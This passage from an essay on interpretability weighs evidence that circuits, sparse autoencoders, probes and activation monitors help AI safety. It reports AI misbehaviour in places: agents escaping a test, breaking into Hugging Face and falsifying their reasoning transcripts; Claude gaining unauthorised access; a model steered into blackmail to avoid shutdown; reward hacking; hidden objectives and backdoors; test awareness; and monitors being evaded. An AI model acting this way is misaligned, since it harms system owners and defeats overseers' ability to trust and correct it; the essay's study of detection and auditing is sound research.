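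The automated search method from 2023 ablates connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. According to Adolfi and colleagues, it is well suited to finding circuits of this modest kind. That would explain why its results can be useful but still contain superfluous parts or vary from run to run.

These worst-case results show that no efficient method is likely to work for every network, but trained networks could still be easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that NP-complete questions can be translated into a standard logic problem, and solvers for that problem often do well in practice. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. Wang and colleagues found a useful one by following the largest effects back from the output.

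Hadad and colleagues show both what is possible in practice and what it costs. They wanted circuits that provably stay within a tolerance δ of the network on every input z in a small region around each test image:

|C(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ

Their program joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses a verification program to prove that the two outputs cannot differ by more than the allowed amount. They tested it on small image-recognition networks, including ones for digits and traffic signs. An ordinary search, which checks the circuit only on sample images, took less than a third of a second on average, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of its circuits, depending on the dataset, met the standard throughout the region. All the certified circuits met it and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes on average to find. Verification programs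 also cannot yet handle the largest models. The proof covers only the chosen region, so the circuit and the network could still disagree on images outside it.

### Tests with known answers

The surest way to test a method is to use it on a system that is already understood, as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits, some of which researchers had written into a model by hand. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it has unnecessary parts. The handwritten circuits did well, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The standards are therefore achievable, so the shortfall must come from the discovered circuits or from the models, which may not keep each behaviour in a separate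 part.

For trained models, the best available answers to test a method against are earlier discoveries. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a new way of finding backup heads on GPT-2 small, whose backup heads were already documented, without giving the method that list. The main heads alone had an incompleteness score of 0.474 (lower is better), and the documented circuit had 0.300. A rival method, which looked for the parts that responded most strongly, scored 0.181. But it was poor at finding the actual backup heads, and without the list to check against, people would have taken its low score for success.

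Published answer keys have a weakness now that AI agents do some of this research, because an agent that seems to discover a known circuit may only be remembering it. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including the main types of head and their roles, apparently from memory. It credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

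*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a reasonable standard for a single circuit. Patching the circuit should restore the behaviour, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and a simpler replacement should work in its place. These results should also hold on new examples. The handmade curve detectors are a rare case where researchers built such a replacement. But more than one circuit could meet this standard equally well, so the method used to find the circuit needs testing too.

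A more trustworthy test would use networks with unpublished mechanisms. The organisers could train or build several that give the same answers by different mechanisms, as the clock and pizza networks do, and add backups to some of them. They could also include untrained networks, for which the right response is that there is nothing to find. Investigators would have to identify each network's mechanism and predict the effects of interventions they had not been allowed to try. A method that produced a convincing explanation for any network would fail on the untrained ones, and a method that only matched outputs could not distinguish between the different mechanisms.

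Handmade mechanisms are probably tidier than learned ones, so a method could pass this test and still fail on a large language model. Researchers studying a large model can at least write down their predictions before they intervene, and compare the results with those for random directions and untrained copies of the model. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this when they settled on their labels before replacing Texas with California.

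## Whether knowing the internals has made AI systems safer

An account of a network can pass all of these tests without helping anyone keep an AI system safe. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to compare it with a simpler method on a task they can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests.

### Learned features against a plain probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other methods. They had put a lot of work into SAEs, and reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to expose a deceptive model, they should already do something useful that other methods could not easily match. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open chatbot model. A request for help with a crime counted as harmful even if a jailbreak disguised it, but a prompt that quoted the same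 request only to ask how many words it contained counted as harmless.

The researchers trained their classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on another that differed in almost every respect.

| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench, a public test set | AdvBench, another public test set |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Requests that only look toxic, and Google's own chat data |
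| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-plays | Two others |
| Harmless uses of a harmful text | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms |
| Number of prompts | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The simple method was a linear probe on the activations h at layer 20, which computes

score = w · h + b

and learns one weight for each of the thousands of numbers in h. The SAE version uses only k of the SAE's learned features:

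score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ + b

Each feature activation f is close to a linear function of h, so the SAE version can express little that the plain probe can't. Smith and colleagues hoped the SAE version would still do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one with thousands of weights.

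Instead, the plain probe did better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.) A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fit them and did well on other prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

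Part of the trouble was that the SAE reconstructed the activations imperfectly. When the researchers trained a plain probe on the reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They were less sure what explained the rest of the problem. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, the SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or it may have learned misleading patterns just as well as the real ones.

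SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions, so a classifier could have done well by using the punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, which presumably helped the plain probe as well.

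Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them, though they did not call them useless. They gave little weight to a single negative result, but were concerned that so few studies had found an important task on which SAEs beat the alternatives. They were surprised by how well the plain probe worked, and recommended such probes as monitors because they need little compute.

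A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. SAEs occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods, such as looking for the texts that most strongly activate a plain probe, could also find misleading patterns in the data about as well as SAEs. According to Smith and colleagues, the main exception was data with many wrong labels, where SAEs had an advantage.

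Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argued in a report on detecting personal information for the Japanese firm Rakuten that these tests may have underrated SAEs for real use. It said most of them used clean, well-labelled data that hardly changed between training and testing. The objection is reasonable for some of the tests, but DeepMind's team deliberately changed the data between training and testing, and the SAE probes did worse because of it.

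SAEs also did badly at changing behaviour. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark, compared them with prompting, finetuning and other ways to steer a language model, and even simple methods outperformed them. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern, since a plain steering vector was enough to suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

These results count against SAEs but not against using models' internal activations, which the plain probe and the steering vector both do. Neither method required knowing how the model computes harmful intent or recognises a test. The researchers needed labelled or contrasting examples and a single direction in activation space.

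A direction that reveals a problem may also be no use for fixing it. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues studied 16 models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Anthropic had earlier reported that simple probes could catch such models, using a direction derived from six questions. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch the backdoors off with a direction built from the same questions, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a person who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

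### Looking for a planted fault

Detecting harmful prompts is a convenient test because researchers know in advance what they are looking for, whereas an auditor of a new model usually doesn't. Auditing games, such as the one with red and blue teams that Amodei described, imitate the auditor's situation.

In 2025, Anthropic held a game in which four teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. Its researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. For instance, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. The teams did not know any of this. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

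The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attacks on the model's behaviour, and searches through the training data. Their success showed that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but not how much the internal tools contributed, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data. The data included invented documents about reward models, which are a very strong clue to anyone who can search for them. To separate the effects of the two kinds of access, the organisers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data and the model's answers.

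In a later test that comes closer to this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, outperformed the baseline agents and could succeed even without the model's training data. This matters because an outside auditor may not have that data, and real training data is unlikely to contain a description of the fault.

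The absolute numbers are less impressive. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, gives a success rate of 12% to 15%, which was four to five times that of the baselines. The baselines therefore succeeded about 3% of the time, and agents with the new tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts. An audit that finds nothing would be weak evidence that a model is safe. If an auditor thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden fault, and the audit finds 15% of faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result would lower that chance only to

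(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8) ≈ 17.5%

Positive findings need checking too. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can directly check a description against the model's thoughts. A description can also contain false details and still allow a good reconstruction. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions depend on which layer the researchers read, and recommends independent checks even on themes that recur. The style of the descriptions also comes partly from how the system was trained. Before the main training, Anthropic taught it to write descriptions using examples in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model's thoughts might sound like, so they would read like an inner monologue even if nothing in the model resembles one.

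Planted faults may also be too easy to find. Researchers usually plant them by finetuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and this can leave stronger traces in the activations than broad training would. A tool that finds planted faults could still miss a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training.

### Neurons as safety tools

If a model's own neurons are readable, a developer may be able to skip the training that SAEs and probes require. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models in their second study. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and what the Jacobian lens shows they add to the output.

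The researchers used neurons as detectors by flagging any text that produced a high activation. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore usually the better choice for a developer who already has good examples of some kind of misuse. Neurons could be more useful for a new kind of misuse that nobody has collected examples of yet.

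Neurons did better at steering. Adding the fixed vector that a neuron writes changed the models' behaviour about as well as adding vectors trained for the purpose. Shone and Dunlap's method avoids this training, but they don't show that neurons can produce a safer model than existing methods can. Simple methods were already hard to beat in the *AXBENCH* comparison.

#### Hidden behaviour in finetuned models

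One auditing method compares each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers tested it on models deliberately given backdoors, emergent misalignment or subliminally learned preferences. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In subliminal learning, a model picks up preferences from data that seem unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. Reading the training data would probably not help much in finding these preferences, so subliminal learning is a good case for examining a model's internals.

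Shone and Dunlap found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built methods that let an auditor find it from the weights. Finetuning mostly seemed to reuse functions that the neurons already had, so an auditor can still use descriptions made for the original model. The methods need the original model for comparison. Someone who finetunes an open model has it, but there may be no clean original if a fault developed during the first round of training. As with the auditing games, it is also not yet known how well the methods work on faults that nobody planted.

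#### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about cyberattacks, from a model. They usually test the result by asking the model questions on the subject, and if its answers are wrong, they conclude that the knowledge is gone.

Shone and Dunlap examined how each method lowered the scores of public models that other researchers had put through such "unlearning". Most of the methods appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them. Those that worked beyond the texts used in training seemed to create something like a backdoor, in which the model detects the dangerous subject and switches to a different behaviour. A company that relied only on the test score might release such a model believing that nobody could recover the knowledge.

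This is one of the better examples of an internal explanation with practical consequences. It is useful because it shows how the model produces its wrong answers, which a single direction for "cybersecurity" would not have shown. But a developer could detect the same problem with simpler tests, by briefly retraining the model on harmless material or trying many unusual prompts and seeing whether the right answers come back. Studying the neurons can help explain why they come back and where a better method would have to act.

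### When the connections matter

Supporters of reverse-engineering need cases where knowing how parts connect leads to a better result than knowing the parts alone. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary case involving features that look alike but have different effects.

When a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?", several of its features for "green" are active. Two of them respond to similar texts and promote similar words, but inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect. The researchers found that the ineffective feature mostly affects later features for the codes programmers use to specify colours, while the effective one affects features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the ineffective feature should matter when someone asks for the colour code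 of green, and inhibiting it did change the code from green to blue.

To measure the benefit, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. If it put the right feature in place r out of n, its score was

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

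| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing. Adding the connections helped only modestly, and ten groups is a very small sample. The table also leaves out a simpler method. With at most five candidates, a researcher can inhibit each one in turn and see which changes the answer. Connections would save effort if there were thousands of candidates, or if nobody knew which prompt would reveal the effect.

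Goel and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In a well-known test, an AI assistant learns that a person plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail them. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses. Several of the model's features seemed to represent desperation, but only one was connected to features for acting on it, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

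An auditor could use this experiment to decide which of the features to monitor. To make the choice, the researchers needed to know only one link of a circuit, not how Haiku decides whether to blackmail someone. Because they had to push the feature artificially, the experiment shows what the feature can cause but doesn't show that it has caused blackmail in ordinary use.

### Audits, investigations and monitors in 2026

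#### Audits before release

Developers release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety test results. Internal methods now contribute to the audits behind these documents. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not write this down.

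According to Dubach, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. An auditor who read only the model's words would have missed much of this. But benchmark problems also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and format, so a comparison with real coding work in the same format would show more clearly how much of the gap comes from the model recognising a test.

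Finding such awareness makes a safety test easier to interpret, and steering can remove some of the awareness. Neither makes the model itself safer unless the developer changes the training, adds a safeguard or delays the release.

#### Investigations after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed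 better ones.

As far as METR's and OpenAI's reports show, nobody examined the internals of the main model involved in the break-in, either during it or afterwards. Neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query that model. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them, and OpenAI's report did not contain them either.

Henry takes this as a reason to build tools that read a model's activations. That is a fair argument, since agents can edit a transcript more easily than their own activations. But the incident doesn't show that reading text is inadequate. If OpenAI is right, the simplest remedy was to turn on its existing monitor, which reads written reasoning. The company said the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

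Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a misconfigured test, and a fourth during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The company blamed its own operational security, its models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so it did not need a new look inside the models to identify them.

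Finding out what caused those tendencies is harder. Lindsey's team, which has worked on both sets of incidents, changes the context, runs the model again and inspects its activations. The team also looks for the components involved, and AI agents have had some early success at this. Changing the context and rerunning the model are black-box experiments, so internal methods are one part of the investigation. The contribution of these methods will be clearer when a developer changes its training because of a cause found with them and the behaviour becomes rarer.

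#### Monitors during training and use

A black-box monitor is usually a second language model that reads what an AI system writes and does. A white-box monitor reads activations. The simplest kind calculates one direction from the difference between two averages,

d = average of h when the model cheats − average of h when it does not

and raises an alarm when h · d is high. This takes a single multiplication per position, so it costs far less than having another large model read everything.

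Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors based on a direction of this kind. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick, such as copying the answers, instead of doing the task. In tests of three open models on three benchmarks, Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of attempts. Goodfire derived the direction from simple artificial examples of code, then checked what it represented by finding the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well in speed tests, and another was about an image program that hid information in its output to cheat at its task. Neither resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something more general than a style of code, although top examples can mislead, as they did with BERT.

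The monitors caught cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning, and they worked on kinds of data absent from their training. This is among the best evidence that white-box monitoring can add to monitoring of the written reasoning. However, it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result, and the behaviour is common enough to give a monitor many chances to find it.

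Rare behaviour is much harder to monitor. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of harmful requests and only 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged requests is harmful. An AUROC close to 1, like that of DeepMind's probe, does not guarantee even this performance. A company could still use the probe to select requests for a slower, more accurate monitor, which would then not have to check the rest.

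Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on its methods for translating activations into text. Lindsey says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence but can catch problems that black-box monitoring misses. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, warning that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness and failure modes are poorly understood.

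White-box monitors could also lose their value if developers use them in training. A model rewarded for activations that look harmless may learn to produce them while it goes on misbehaving. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this worry about descriptions of activations, and it applies equally to probes. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some monitors out of training.

### A comparison that would settle it

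So far, the strongest results for safety have come from reading or changing activations without working out the algorithm that produces them. Reverse-engineering has not been tested as directly. Organisers could test it with an auditing game in which they control what each team has access to.

They would need a dozen or more models with different faults, and some with none. The faults should emerge from the broad training that companies really use, not from a few narrow examples. Teams of similar skill would have the same time and computing power, but different access:

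- the model's answers and written reasoning;
- those and the training data;
- the answers and reasoning, together with probes, steering vectors and text descriptions of activations;
- all the tools in the third group, plus circuits.

Comparing the first and third groups would show how much internal access helps, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much reverse-engineering adds. The second group would show whether searching the data works as well as either. Organisers should count false alarms as well as discoveries, because a team that reports ten possible faults in every model will often be right about one.

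Each team should then try to repair its model, and the organisers should test the repairs in situations the teams have not seen. If reverse-engineering has a special advantage, it ought to appear in this test. A team that knows only a direction can suppress it, but doing so may damage other abilities or leave a second route to the same behaviour. Knowing the mechanism should allow a team to predict both problems. If repairs based on circuits lasted no better than ordinary retraining, the extra work would be hard to justify on grounds of safety.

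Adding a probe to a text monitor should be compared with adding a second text monitor. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 incidents, and adding a probe raises the total to 90. This alone doesn't show an advantage for white-box monitoring, because a second text monitor with different instructions might also have caught ten more. A fair test would compare the two additions at the same total cost and with the same number of false alarms, on incidents that include attempts to hide bad behaviour. If the probe still caught more, it would be worth using even if nobody could explain how the model computes what the probe detects.
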